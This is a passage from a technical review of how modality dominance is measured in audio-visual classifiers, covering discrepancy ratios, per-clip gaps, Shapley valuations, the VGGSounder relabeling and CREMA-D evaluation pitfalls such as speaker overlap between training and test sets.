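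The audio-visual ratio is noisy when computed on a single batch. Suppose the confidences vary from clip to clip with a standard deviation of 0.35, and a batch has 64 clips. Each modality's mean confidence then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the true means are 0.75 for audio and 0.30 for visual, and the errors are independent, the ratio is 2.5 with a standard error of about 0.4. Most of this error comes from the visual mean, since 0.04 is a larger share of 0.30 than of 0.75.

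Noise in the ratio does the most harm when the branches are nearly equal, because it then determines which one seems to be ahead. With the 2022 formula and $\alpha = 0.5$, whichever encoder leads in a batch loses about half of its gradient. Over many batches, each encoder would lose about a quarter, even though neither dominates. The smooth 2024 formula avoids most of this loss.

These defects seem to do little harm in training. Wei and colleagues replaced the ratio with the difference between the summed confidences, and accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds stayed at 65.4% for OGM and went from 67.0% to 66.9% for OPM. The difference is a much cruder signal. With 32 clips, an average audio lead of 0.1 per clip gives a difference of 3.2, and $\tanh(3.2 - 1)$ is 0.98, so the method acts at nearly full strength. The cruder version works about as well, which suggests that the method depends mostly on which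 modality is ahead and little on the exact size of the lead.

They also tried five ways of dividing the offset $b$ between the branches. The accuracy of each method changed by at most 1.4 points on CREMA-D and 0.7 points on Kinetics-Sounds. This suggests that the choice of division has little effect on training, but it does not show what the ratio's value should be, because the logit split is not unique and they compared only final accuracies.

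### Does the ratio inherit the problem it monitors?

Vo and colleagues object to the discrepancy ratio on principle. They argue that, like any signal from the joint loss, it mostly reflects whichever modality already dominates.

They call it a ratio of gradient magnitudes, which is slightly wrong, because Peng and colleagues compute it from confidences without using gradients. The objection still holds in another form, because the confidences depend on $W_a$, $W_v$ and $b$, which the joint loss trains. Once the audio scores are enough to classify the training clips, the loss does little to increase the visual scores. Visual confidence can then stay low even when the visual features are good, so the ratio is a poor guide to whether the visual encoder needs more training.

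Vo and colleagues also use this argument to explain why enlarging the weaker encoder's gradient had worked so badly for Wei and colleagues. The evidence is weak. When they replaced the ratio with their own probes, which do not depend on the joint loss, enlarging the gradient still did little, so the ratio was probably not the main reason it had failed. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 62.7% on CREMA-D, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds for the new method, and from 79.1% to 79.2% on Kinetics-Sounds. Wei and colleagues had gained 0.3 and 0.9 points with the ratio.

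OGM-GE, which relies on the supposedly biased ratio, reached 69.1% on CREMA-D in the same experiments by Vo and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from the added noise. But the ratio only has to identify which modality to slow down, and a biased ratio can do that when the imbalance is large. When the two branches are nearly balanced, the bias could matter more, and it would not be detectable from the ratio itself.

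### Ratios of accuracies and the effect of chance

Dividing accuracies instead of confidences avoids the problem of over- and underconfident branches, but the ratio still depends on the number of classes. In the running example, the raw ratio of the branch accuracies is 0.55/0.30, or 1.83. Subtracting the chance accuracy of 0.167 from both leaves 0.383 and 0.133, and their ratio is about 2.9. With the 31 classes of Kinetics-Sounds, chance accuracy is only 0.032, and the same branch accuracies give a corrected ratio of 1.9. A raw ratio of 1.83 can therefore occur whether the visual branch has learned rather little or quite a lot.

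In the extreme case, where the visual branch only guesses, an audio accuracy of 0.55 gives a raw ratio of 3.3 with six classes and 17 with 31 classes, though the visual branch has learned nothing in either case. The corrected ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

The corrected ratio becomes unstable when visual accuracy is close to chance. Fernando and colleagues' plain joint model on CREMA-D had 58.0% audio accuracy and 22.7% visual accuracy, which gives a raw ratio of 2.6 and a corrected ratio of 6.9. If the visual accuracy were 1.5 points higher or lower, which is about the sampling error on a test set of 744 clips, the corrected ratio would be 5.5 or 9.1. The dominance gap is 35.3 points with or without the correction, because subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels chance. It is also more stable, since an error of 1.5 points in the visual accuracy changes it by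 only 1.5 points.

*AVI-Bench*, the benchmark for language models that take in sound and images, has to compare scores from tasks with different levels of chance. A model that guesses on a yes/no question is right half the time, while a model that guesses where in a picture a sound comes from is almost never right. The benchmark therefore corrects a score $m$ for the chance level $c$ and divides by the room above chance:

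$$\tilde m = \max\left(0, \frac{m - c}{1 - c}\right)$$

For the running example, this gives 0.46 for audio and 0.16 for visual. The ratio is still 2.9, because the division by $1 - c$ cancels, but the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.30. Every score below chance becomes 0, so a branch that is systematically wrong looks the same as one at chance.

The benchmark's measure of imbalance, the gap divided by the sum of the two scores, has an extra factor of 2 in its final form:

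$$\Delta = \frac{2\,|A - V|}{A + V}$$

Here $A$ is the score on tasks that depend mainly on sound and $V$ is the score on tasks that depend mainly on vision. If $r = A/V$, then $\Delta = 2|r-1|/(r+1)$, so $\Delta$ contains the same information as the ratio except for which modality leads. For example, ratios of 2.5 and 0.4 both give 0.86. Unlike the ratio, $\Delta$ can't exceed 2, and a ratio of 1,000 gives just under 2.

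To reward models that are good at both, the benchmark multiplies a model's average score by $1 - \Delta/2$. This lowers the average from 64.2 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison, and from 13.1 to 5.5 for NExT-GPT, an earlier open model.

Chance accuracy still affects $\Delta$ after dividing by the sum, because it cancels in the gap but not in the sum. In the running example, $\Delta$ is 0.59 for the raw accuracies and 0.97 after subtracting chance. If neither model gets any answers right, the formula becomes 0/0, and the benchmark sets $\Delta$ to 2. This suits a score that should penalise weak models, but for diagnosing dominance it would label a classifier as completely imbalanced when both of its branches had failed equally.

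## Measuring dominance in single clips and groups of clips

Dominance gaps and discrepancy ratios summarize many clips in one number, and very different sets of clips can produce the same number. Suppose that an audio branch classifies 70% of clips correctly and a visual branch 40%, a gap of 30 points. The audio branch may be right on every clip that the visual branch gets right, in which case the images never help. Or the visual branch may be right on all of the 30% that the audio branch misses, and a classifier that always follows the sound will fail on those clips. Examples include a silent action in a dataset of mostly noisy ones and a drum solo under a voice-over.

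### Sorting clips by their easier modality

An early demonstration came from Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Balanced Audiovisual Dataset for Imbalance Analysis*. They trained one model on the sound and another on the images, and averaged the probability that each model gave to a clip's correct class over the $E$ epochs of its training:

$$\hat u_i^m = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e^m(y_i \mid x_i^m)$$

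Here $m$ is the modality and $x_i^m$ is that part of clip $i$. A clip that a model learns to classify early gets a higher score than one it learns late. Xia and colleagues call a clip audio-preferred if $\hat u_i^a > \hat u_i^v$ and visual-preferred if the visual score is higher. They then compared accuracies (in %) within each group of test clips:

| Test clips | Audio-only model | Visual-only model | Ordinary joint model | OGM-GE | Wu and colleagues' method |
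|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds, all | 51.52 | 47.67 | 61.73 | 64.57 | 66.35 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, audio-preferred | 54.32 | 42.28 | 60.96 | 63.20 | 64.51 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, visual-preferred | 31.23 | 86.43 | 69.09 | 74.44 | 80.75 |
| VGGSound, all | 41.25 | 32.44 | 48.65 | 50.89 | 50.32 |
| VGGSound, audio-preferred | 45.39 | 28.65 | 52.38 | 53.43 | 52.68 |
| VGGSound, visual-preferred | 10.86 | 51.67 | 27.50 | 35.63 | 37.37 |

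On the visual-preferred clips of Kinetics-Sounds, the visual-only model scored 86.43% and the joint model 69.09%, although the joint model was 14 points ahead on the whole test set. Each model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracies on the two groups, which implies that only about one clip in eight was visual-preferred. The joint model's 17-point deficit on these clips therefore lowers its overall accuracy by about 2 points.

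Part of the visual-only model's lead comes from the way Xia and colleagues chose the clips. Suppose two models are each right on half of the clips, their errors are independent, and each gives the correct class a score of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. The clips on which the visual model gives the correct class a higher score are exactly those that it gets right and the audio model gets wrong. Its accuracy on that group is 100%, so no joint model could beat it. A fairer test would sort the clips with one set of single-modality models and evaluate a second set, trained from different random seeds, to remove the luck of a particular training run.

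Comparisons between joint models are safer, because no joint model was used to sort the clips. Wu and colleagues' method beat ordinary joint training by almost 12 points on the visual-preferred clips of Kinetics-Sounds and by less than 4 on the audio-preferred ones. But there are so few visual-preferred clips that they account for less than a third of the method's overall gain of 4.6 points.

Xia and colleagues also built a dataset of 34,000 clips in 30 classes, in which the difference between the two scores varies evenly. On this dataset, OGM-GE and Wu and colleagues' method had nearly the same overall accuracy, 72.27% and 72.01%. But OGM-GE scored 78.92% on audio-preferred clips and 63.59% on visual-preferred clips, while Wu and colleagues' method scored 72.46% and 71.41%. No joint model beat both the audio-only model on audio-preferred clips (77.76%) and the visual-only model on visual-preferred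 clips (67.58%).

When Xia and colleagues kept only clips whose two scores differed by more than 0.2 or 0.4, the single-modality models did even better relative to the joint ones. The researchers attribute this to noise in the less useful modality, and they may be right. But a stricter threshold also strengthens the selection effect, so some of the trend would appear without noise.

Grouping clips by something that no model produced avoids the circularity. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) groups them by noise level and tests six speech recognisers that use both sound and video of the speaker. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, sound's share of the Shapley contributions fell from its level on clean speech to between 39% and 46% in most of the models. In one recogniser, Auto-AVSR, it stayed at about 57% at every noise level. Testing on clean speech alone would not have revealed this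 difference in how the models adapt to noise.

### The modality gap of one clip

Sorting by preference puts a clip with scores of 0.51 and 0.50 in the same group as one with 0.9 and 0.1. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Multimodal Imbalance*, keep the size of the difference. Their modality gap for clip $i$ uses the same confidences as the discrepancy ratio, which are the correct-class probabilities from the two halves of the logit split:

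$$g_i = q_i^a - q_i^v$$

The gap runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the audio branch is more confident in the right answer. Liu and colleagues compute it after a warm-up phase, in which the network trains on the joint loss plus a separate loss for each half of the split.

On CREMA-D, the gaps of the training clips form two humps, a tall one near zero and a low one far to the right. Liu and colleagues describe this shape with a two-component Gaussian mixture, a sum of two bell curves:

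$$p(g) = \pi_0\,\mathcal N(g \mid \mu_0, \sigma_0^2) + \pi_1\,\mathcal N(g \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)$$

Each curve has a centre $\mu$, a spread $\sigma$ and a share of the clips $\pi$. The fit gives a balanced group with 85.7% of the clips, centred at 0.006, and an imbalanced group with 14.3%, centred at 0.697. The average gap in this mixture is about 0.10, which is not typical of either group.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that a clip with gap $g$ belongs to the imbalanced group:

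$$w_1 = \frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(g \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)}{\pi_0\,\mathcal N(g \mid \mu_0, \sigma_0^2) + \pi_1\,\mathcal N(g \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)}$$

Take a clip with six possible emotions. The audio part gives the correct emotion a score of 2.0 and the visual part gives it 0.75, and every other emotion scores 0. The confidences are 0.60 and 0.30, so the gap is 0.30. The height of the tall hump, about 3.3, implies a spread of roughly 0.10 for the balanced group. For the imbalanced group, assume a spread of 0.20. The two terms are then

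$$0.857 \times 0.052 = 0.045, \qquad 0.143 \times 0.279 = 0.040$$

and $w_1 = 0.040/0.085$, or about 0.47. The clip is almost equally likely to belong to either group.

Small changes in the gap change this probability a lot. A gap of 0.20 would give 2.5%, and a gap of 0.40 would give 98%. The assumed spread matters as much. A spread of 0.10 would give this clip a probability of 0.5%, and a spread of 0.30 would give 64%.

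A gap near zero can also mean that both branches do badly. If each gives the correct class a probability of 0.05, the gap is zero, and the mixture puts the clip in the balanced group with clips that both branches classify easily. The mixture also has no component for clips on which the visual branch does better, because Liu and colleagues assume that audio dominates. With the spreads above, a clip with a gap of −0.5 gets only a 0.05% probability of being imbalanced, although the visual branch does far better on it.

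The two humps do not necessarily reflect two kinds of clip either. Softmax confidences tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so their differences cluster near 0 and ±1 even if the difficulty of the clips varies smoothly.

Liu and colleagues suspect that low-quality recordings cause the imbalance in some clips. When they continued training on only the 86% of CREMA-D clips that were more likely balanced than not, accuracy rose from 67.47% to 77.69%. The lower figure is from the warm-up model, which had trained for fewer epochs, so some of the rise may come from the extra training. Continuing with a random 86% of the clips would separate that effect from the effect of selecting balanced clips. The same cut-off kept 75% of the clips in AVE, a dataset of events that are both seen and heard, and 52% in Kinetics-Sounds. Accuracy rose by less than 2 points on both datasets.

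They also trained the network to shrink the gaps, and the height of the peak at zero rose from 3.3 to more than 20. Because the training loss penalizes $g_i^2$, this rise shows that the penalty worked and is not separate evidence of better encoders.

Computing $g_i$ requires the correct label. Liu and colleagues tried a variant that needs no label and measures how far each branch's class probabilities are from uniform. With this variant, a branch that confidently predicts the wrong emotion counts as strong. Training with it gave lower accuracy on all three datasets, for example 78.63% against 80.65% on CREMA-D.

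### Shapley values for one clip

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, use only right and wrong answers. They run the joint model on a clip with the sound alone, the images alone and both, filling in zeros for a missing input. A correct prediction earns as many points as there are inputs, so 1 for a single input and 2 for both, and a wrong one earns nothing. The Shapley formula then divides the points between the modalities:

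| Right from sound | Right from images | Right from both | Value of sound | Value of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| no | yes | no | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The method treats a modality with a value below 1 as low-contributing and gives it extra training on that clip with the other input set to zero. When the joint model is wrong, both values are below 1, so both modalities get extra training. As with Shapley values for a whole dataset, a clip that the model can classify from either input alone gets the same values as one that needs both.

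Wei and colleagues illustrate the measure with two motorcycling clips, one in which the motorcycle is hard to see and one in which a wheel is clearly visible. Their values favour sound for the first clip and images for the second, while OGM-GE's confidence scores favour images even for the first. Two clips are too few to show which measure is right more often.

Scoring a clip takes one prediction per combination of inputs, or $2^n - 1$ predictions for $n$ modalities: three for sound and images, and seven once text is added. Wei and colleagues score every training clip once per epoch after a warm-up. With 15,000 clips, that is 45,000 predictions per epoch, on top of the extra training. A reduced version of their method scores a random 20% of the clips, which takes 9,000 predictions, and gives extra training to whichever modality has the lower average. By their count, the full method needs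 a quarter fewer operations than Gradient-Blending, a balancing method that trains additional single-modality classifiers, and the reduced version needs half as many.

On Kinetics-Sounds, scoring every clip reached 66.92% accuracy, only slightly more than the 66.65% reached by scoring a sample. Ordinary joint training reached 62.30%, and extra training for randomly chosen modalities reached 64.69%, so about half of the improvement over joint training did not depend on scoring clips.

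The full method should help most where neither modality leads on average but individual clips differ. Wei and colleagues built such a dataset, MM-Debiased, with 10 classes and 1,472 test clips. Ordinary joint training scored 83.22% on it and the full method 84.71%, a difference of about 22 clips. OGM-GE and two other balancing methods scored slightly below ordinary training, which Wei and colleagues attribute to these methods ignoring differences between clips. But the gaps are only two to five clips, so the results support only the conclusion that these methods did not help.

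### Labels for what people can see and hear

All of these scores come from networks, so a low visual score can mean that the images are uninformative or that the visual encoder is poor. VGGSounder, a test set by Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), adds human judgments by relabeling the 15,446 test clips of VGGSound. The original labels give one class per clip and do not indicate whether that class is audible, visible or both. For the new labels, annotators chose from about 30 suggested classes per clip, could add others, and marked each class as heard, seen or both.

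Zverev and colleagues checked all the original labels and found that about 48% of the clips had a class that was wrong or was missing from the sound or the images. In the new labels, more than a quarter of the classes are audible but not visible, and very few are visible but not audible. To identify the birds in a clip with background birdsong and no bird in view, a classifier should rely on the sound.

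Zverev and colleagues also introduce modality confusion, the share of clips that a model gets right from one input and wrong from both:

$$\mu_A = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{clips right from sound alone and wrong with both inputs}}{\text{all clips}}$$

The score $\mu_V$ is defined the same way for video alone. A prediction counts as right if at least one predicted class is among the clip's labels. These scores show losses that average accuracy hides. If adding video raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 64% and $\mu_A$ is 4, then 8% of all clips changed from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong.

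Zverev and colleagues put the loss at 4–11% of clips, though individual values in their results range from 2.1% to 15.5%. They tested four embedding models, which turn a clip into features and which they fine-tuned on VGGSound, and seven foundation models, general-purpose systems that answer in text, without fine-tuning. They conclude that the embedding models lean on audio and most foundation models on video. The table gives audio accuracy minus video accuracy, in points, under three scoring rules:

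| Model | Any class right | F1 | Exact set of classes | $\mu_A$ | $\mu_V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedding models* | | | | | |
| CAV-MAE | +8.9 | −0.5 | −6.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepAVFusion | +13.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Equi-AV | +21.9 | +9.0 | +1.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| AV-Siam | +6.0 | −2.1 | −7.0 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| *Foundation models* | | | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −14.6 | −22.5 | −12.7 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
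| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −34.2 | −30.5 | −17.8 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −25.3 | −22.3 | −10.7 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | +6.9 | −9.0 | −7.0 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| Unified-IO 2 | +23.3 | +7.4 | +0.4 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| PandaGPT | +4.1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Ola | +34.5 | +22.9 | +5.4 | 15.5 | 6.8 |

The three early Gemini models do better with video under every scoring rule. For the other models, the better modality often depends on the rule. All four embedding models do better with audio if one correct class is enough, but three of them do better with video if the whole set has to match. This is probably because Zverev and colleagues score audio against the audible classes and video against the visible ones. Clips have more audible classes than visible ones, so with audio a single guess is more likely to be correct, but matching the full set is harder.

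Modality confusion has a similar weakness, because a model can only lose clips that it had right. Ola loses about a quarter of its correct answers whichever modality is added. It classifies 59% of clips correctly from sound and 25% from video, then loses 15.5% of all clips when video is added to sound and 6.8% when sound is added to video. The gap between those two losses could be mistaken for a preference for video. The embedding models' scores have a further problem, because Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each kind of input. Two networks trained on the *same* input also disagree on some clips, and counting those disagreements would show how much of the loss is due to the added modality.

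A model can also lean on video because video takes up more of its input. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) measures how much each modality adds to the score of each word a language model generates. Video contributes more than audio in all nine models, but audio contributes more per input position in eight of them. The paper cautions that contribution per position does not measure a modality's importance.

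Sometimes the added input is misleading. *AVI-Bench* includes tasks whose sound and images contradict each other, and most models scored higher on them without the conflicting input.

### What one clip's score depends on

Like the discrepancy ratio, a clip's modality gap depends on the size of the branches' scores. Multiplying all the scores of both branches by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, but in the CREMA-D example it changes the gap from 0.30 to 0.13 with a factor of 0.5, 0.44 with a factor of 2 and 0.20 with a factor of 4. The gap is smaller at 4 than at 2 because both branches approach certainty. A network whose scores grow during training can therefore move a clip from the balanced group to the imbalanced one and back without changing any prediction. The arbitrary constant in the logit split also shifts a clip's gap.

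Right-or-wrong scores avoid the problem of scale, but a prediction near the boundary between two classes can flip between training runs. If a branch has an even chance of classifying a clip correctly, the share of correct answers over five runs has a standard error of 22 points. Averaging over a group of clips cancels much of this noise, so a difference between groups is better evidence than the result for any single clip. Chandy and colleagues compute a range for one example's Shapley value, but it holds the trained predictors fixed and so leaves out the effect of retraining.

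Human labels also contain errors. On 417 clips that experts annotated with particular care, VGGSounder's final labels reach an F1 score of 0.68. The suggested classes came partly from predictions by six of the eleven tested models, so the labels may favour classes that those models tend to predict. A "visible" label applies to the ten-second clip that a person watched, but if an encoder receives only three still frames, those frames may not include the moment when the event appears.

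## Measured dominance on CREMA-D

CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, is a standard test for methods that counter modality imbalance, and most researchers who use it describe it as dominated by audio. The size and even the direction of that dominance depend on choices that differ between papers, including how long the visual encoder trains, how many frames it receives, and whether the same actors appear in the training and test clips.

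### What people recognise in the clips

CREMA-D contains 7,442 clips of two to three seconds, in which 91 actors speak short scripted sentences. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that 43 women and 48 men aged 20 to 74 spoke 12 sentences at several levels of intensity. Each clip belongs to one of six classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. The actors repeat the same sentences with different emotions, so the words reveal little about the class and a classifier has to use the voice or the face.

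Cao et al., who published the dataset in 2014, also measured how well people recognise the emotions. They recruited 2,443 raters online and presented every clip in three versions: sound only, video only and both together. Each rater judged 90 clips, 30 of each version, as Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2017) explain in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*. That comes to almost 220,000 ratings, or about ten for each version of each clip. The table compares the raters' recognition rates (in %) with the accuracies of the networks that Peng and colleagues trained in 2022:

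| | Sound only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40.9 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| Networks of Peng and colleagues | 52.5 | 41.9 | 51.7 |

People were 17.3 points more accurate with video alone than with audio alone, while the networks were 10.6 points more accurate with audio alone. Adding audio to video raised people's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the joint network was slightly less accurate than the audio-only one.

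The human rates therefore do not support the idea that the faces in CREMA-D are less informative than the voices. But they are only loosely comparable to a network's accuracy. The raters watched a moving face, while Peng and colleagues' visual encoder received one still frame per clip. The audio-only network had trained on thousands of labelled recordings, which may be why it beat the raters on sound. The human rates also refer to the emotion the actor intended, whereas Peng and colleagues say their labels came from the raters. If so, the networks were learning to predict the perceived emotion, which is a slightly different task.

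Averaging a branch's accuracy over all six classes also hides differences between emotions. Cao et al. found that people can recognise anger and happiness well from one modality, but need sound and images together to recognise disgust and fear accurately.

### Networks trained on one input

Later studies trained their own unimodal references on CREMA-D, and the results differ widely. The table gives accuracies in % and differences in percentage points. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) re-implemented 19 multimodal methods under a common protocol. "New speakers" means no actor appears in both the training and the test clips.

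| Study | Set-up | Audio only | Visual only | Audio minus visual | Joint model | Fusion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | one frame, ResNet-18, random split, 744 test clips | 52.5 | 41.9 | 10.6 | 51.7 | −0.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | benchmark of balancing methods | 59.4 | 58.1 | 1.3 | 65.5 | 6.1 |
| Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout | specialised encoders, 1,116 test clips | 61.9 | 60.7 | 1.2 | 62.6 | 0.7 |
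| Rheude and colleagues | ResNets on video frames, new speakers, five folds | 60.8 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 67.2 | 6.4 |
| *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification* | one frame, ResNet-18, new speakers | 58.2 | 62.8 | −4.6 | 56.7 | −6.1 |

The audio-only accuracies of the last four studies lie within four points of each other, while the visual-only accuracies range from 31.9% to 62.8%. Most of the disagreement about CREMA-D therefore concerns how much a network can learn from the images. Fernando and colleagues' reference accuracies, 59.3% for audio and 61.0% for images, are close to those of Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout.

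The single-modality figures in the last row come from pairs of networks whose class scores the researchers averaged, which usually adds a little accuracy. In the same paper's experiments on synthetic data, a pair of networks beat a single one by two or three points. The video networks also trained for 256 epochs, while the audio networks and the joint network trained for 64. Part of the joint model's 6.1-point deficit may therefore come from its visual encoder's shorter training and not from competition between the encoders.

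*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* also contains indirect evidence on single networks. It uses a rule for choosing how many audio and video networks to include in an ensemble, which gives each modality a share proportional to the inverse of its validation loss. If the rule recommends a share $s$ of video networks, then

$$\frac{\text{audio loss}}{\text{video loss}} = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

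For an ensemble of ten networks trained on all the data, with one frame per clip, the rule recommends 5.45 video networks. The audio loss is therefore about 1.20 times the video loss, so the images are the better input. The recommended numbers for other amounts of data give these ratios:

| Audio training data | Video training data | Frames | Audio loss divided by video loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | 1 | 1.20 |
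| all | all | 4 | 1.36 |
| one third | one third | 1 | 0.83 |
| all | one third | 1 | 0.59 |
| one third | all | 1 | 1.69 |

Cutting both training sets to a third reverses the order, and the audio-only network has the lower loss. The images seem to need more data before they become the better input, at least for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. More frames also help the video network, although the four-frame version also has a different design, with filters that extend over time. Which modality is stronger on CREMA-D therefore depends partly on how many clips and frames the visual encoder receives.

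### Equal references and a weak visual encoder

When the reference accuracies are nearly equal, as in the models of Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, joint training causes nearly all of the gap between the joint model's branches. The same holds for Fernando and colleagues, whose audio branch fell 1.3 points short of its reference and whose visual branch fell 38.3 points short.

Because the reference accuracies on CREMA-D are nearly equal, two branches of about equal accuracy are a reasonable target for a balancing method there, unlike on the sound-oriented VGGSound. But branches with equal accuracy do not necessarily get the same clips right, so near-equal references do not show how much the joint model should gain from combining them.

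The choice of references can reverse the interpretation of the same gap. Vo and colleagues measured a gap of 12.5 points with probes on saved checkpoints of an ordinary joint model (26.8 points with probes during training). If the references in their pipeline were 10.6 points apart, as in the study by Peng and colleagues, joint training would have added only 1.9 of the 12.5 points. If the references were 1.2 points apart, it would have added 11.3.

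The probes from the same experiments favour the second interpretation. Vo and colleagues probed the encoders that several balancing methods had trained, always with three frames per clip and ResNet-18 encoders:

| Training method | Audio probe | Visual probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 58.7 | 46.1 | 12.5 |
| OGM-GE | 58.0 | 51.7 | 6.4 |
| InfoReg | 60.8 | 58.0 | 2.9 |
| G-Blend (Gradient-Blending) | 57.8 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
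| AGM | 55.3 | 17.7 | 37.6 |
| MILES | 59.8 | 19.6 | 40.2 |

InfoReg, which regulates how much information each encoder acquires, produced a visual encoder with a probe accuracy of 58.0%. This design can therefore reach at least that accuracy from the images, and the ordinary joint model's visual encoder fell about 12 points short of it. Showing this shortfall does not require a separate visual-only model, although training one might show that the true shortfall is larger.

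Three of the balancing methods left the visual encoder worse than ordinary joint training did. AGM, which adjusts gradients using Shapley values, left it almost at chance (16.7%). So did MILES on average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points across five seeds. MILES had nearly equalised the two branches in its original experiments. Vo and colleagues switched it to ResNet-18 encoders without retuning its published settings, which may explain the difference. The audio probe barely changes across these six methods, while the visual probe ranges from near chance to 58%.

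### How the baseline changes the gain

Researchers often take the accuracy that a balancing method adds to joint training as a sign of how much dominance had cost. For OGM-GE, the best-known of these methods, that gain on CREMA-D has ranged from 10.2 points to none:

| Experiment | Frames | Joint training | With OGM-GE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | 51.7 | 61.9 | 10.2 |
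| Vo and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 60.30 | 62.47 | 2.17 |
| Vo and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | 61.59 | 69.14 | 7.55 |
| *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification*, new speakers | 1 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 |

OGM-GE reached nearly the same accuracy, 61.9% and 62.47%, in the two one-frame experiments with 744 test clips. The ordinary joint model improved by 8.6 points between them, which accounts for almost all of the drop in OGM-GE's gain. Others could reproduce the accuracy that Peng and colleagues reported for OGM-GE, but most of their 10.2-point gain came from the weakness of their joint model. A better-trained joint model recovers most of that gain without any balancing.

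It is hard to tell what improved the joint model. Vo and colleagues used a different type of spectrogram from Peng and colleagues, and a final classifier with several layers instead of a single linear layer. Either change could matter, and the training schedules may also differ.

The comparison of one frame with three is cleaner, because both experiments come from the same group. Two extra frames raised the accuracy of ordinary joint training by only 1.3 points, from 60.30% to 61.59%, but raised OGM-GE's accuracy by 6.7 points. The extra frames probably contain useful information that the joint model hardly uses because its visual encoder stops learning early. If so, dominance lowers accuracy more when the visual input contains more information, because the model leaves more of it unused.

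This contradicts part of what Vo and colleagues write about the one-frame setting. They say they chose it for their ablation experiments because it widens the modality gap and amplifies the differences between methods. But in their results, the same four training configurations differ by up to 2.4 points with one frame and 9.9 points with three.

Vo and colleagues also ran OGM without the added noise in another three-frame pipeline, which was built for the method OPM and uses a single-layer classifier. OGM raised accuracy there from 59.20% to 63.74%, a gain of 4.5 points. The run that gained 7.55 points had both the added noise and a different classifier, so comparing the two gains does not show how much the noise contributed.

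Random variation between training runs adds several more points of uncertainty. Vo and colleagues trained OGM-GE with 15 random seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 66.94% to 70.83%. Their estimate of how much their own probe-based boost adds to OGM-GE fell from 2.31 points with the first five seeds to 2.06 with ten and 1.60 with fifteen, and they describe the first five as favourable draws. The boost's effect on individual seeds ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.5. Many earlier comparisons on CREMA-D use single runs, so differences of one or two points between methods mean little.

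Vo and colleagues report accuracy at the epoch with the best test accuracy. On 744 clips, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best result from 100 epochs is partly due to chance. Choosing the best epoch also raises the reported accuracy of ordinary joint training, but it raises it more for methods whose accuracy fluctuates more from epoch to epoch.

### The same actors in training and test

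CREMA-D has no standard split into training and test clips. Rheude and colleagues point out that the official repository's only guidance on splitting is to keep the training and test subjects separate. Many papers instead split the clips at random. Peng and colleagues assigned 6,698 clips to training and validation and 744 to testing, and later papers, including those on several balancing methods, reused their split.

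A random split puts nearly every actor in both the training portion and the test set. Each actor appears in about 82 clips, of which on average about 74 go into the training portion and 8 into the test set, so it is practically impossible for an actor to appear only in the test set. This overlap is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the model during training.

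Recognising the actor helps only if the network has also learned how that actor expresses different emotions, because each actor performs all six. A network trained on one actor's neutral, sad and angry faces can compare a new picture of that actor with them, and it can do the same with the pitch and loudness of the actor's voice. These comparisons don't help with a new speaker, so accuracy on a random split overstates how well the classifier would work on people outside the dataset.

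A subject-independent split avoids the problem by putting all of an actor's clips in the same set. The TensorFlow machine-learning library has a version of the dataset, *crema d*, with such a split: 5,144 training, 738 validation and 1,556 test clips. But it contains only audio, and the audio-visual studies discussed here did not adopt it.

*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification* compares six balancing methods on the random split and on a subject-independent one. OGM here is the official OGM-GE code, and the accuracies are in %:

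| Method | New speakers | Shared speakers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUG | 65.0 | 80.9 | 15.9 |
| LFM | 63.2 | 80.1 | 16.9 |
| ReconBoost | 61.7 | 75.4 | 13.7 |
| MMPareto | 61.2 | 69.1 | 7.9 |
| InfoReg | 59.7 | 69.0 | 9.3 |
| OGM | 56.7 | 63.4 | 6.7 |

Every method lost accuracy on new speakers, and those with the highest scores on the random split tended to lose most. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 17.5 points to 8.3, so about half of the apparent progress since OGM-GE disappears. The six methods ranked in the same order on both splits, so the random split did not change which method came out best.

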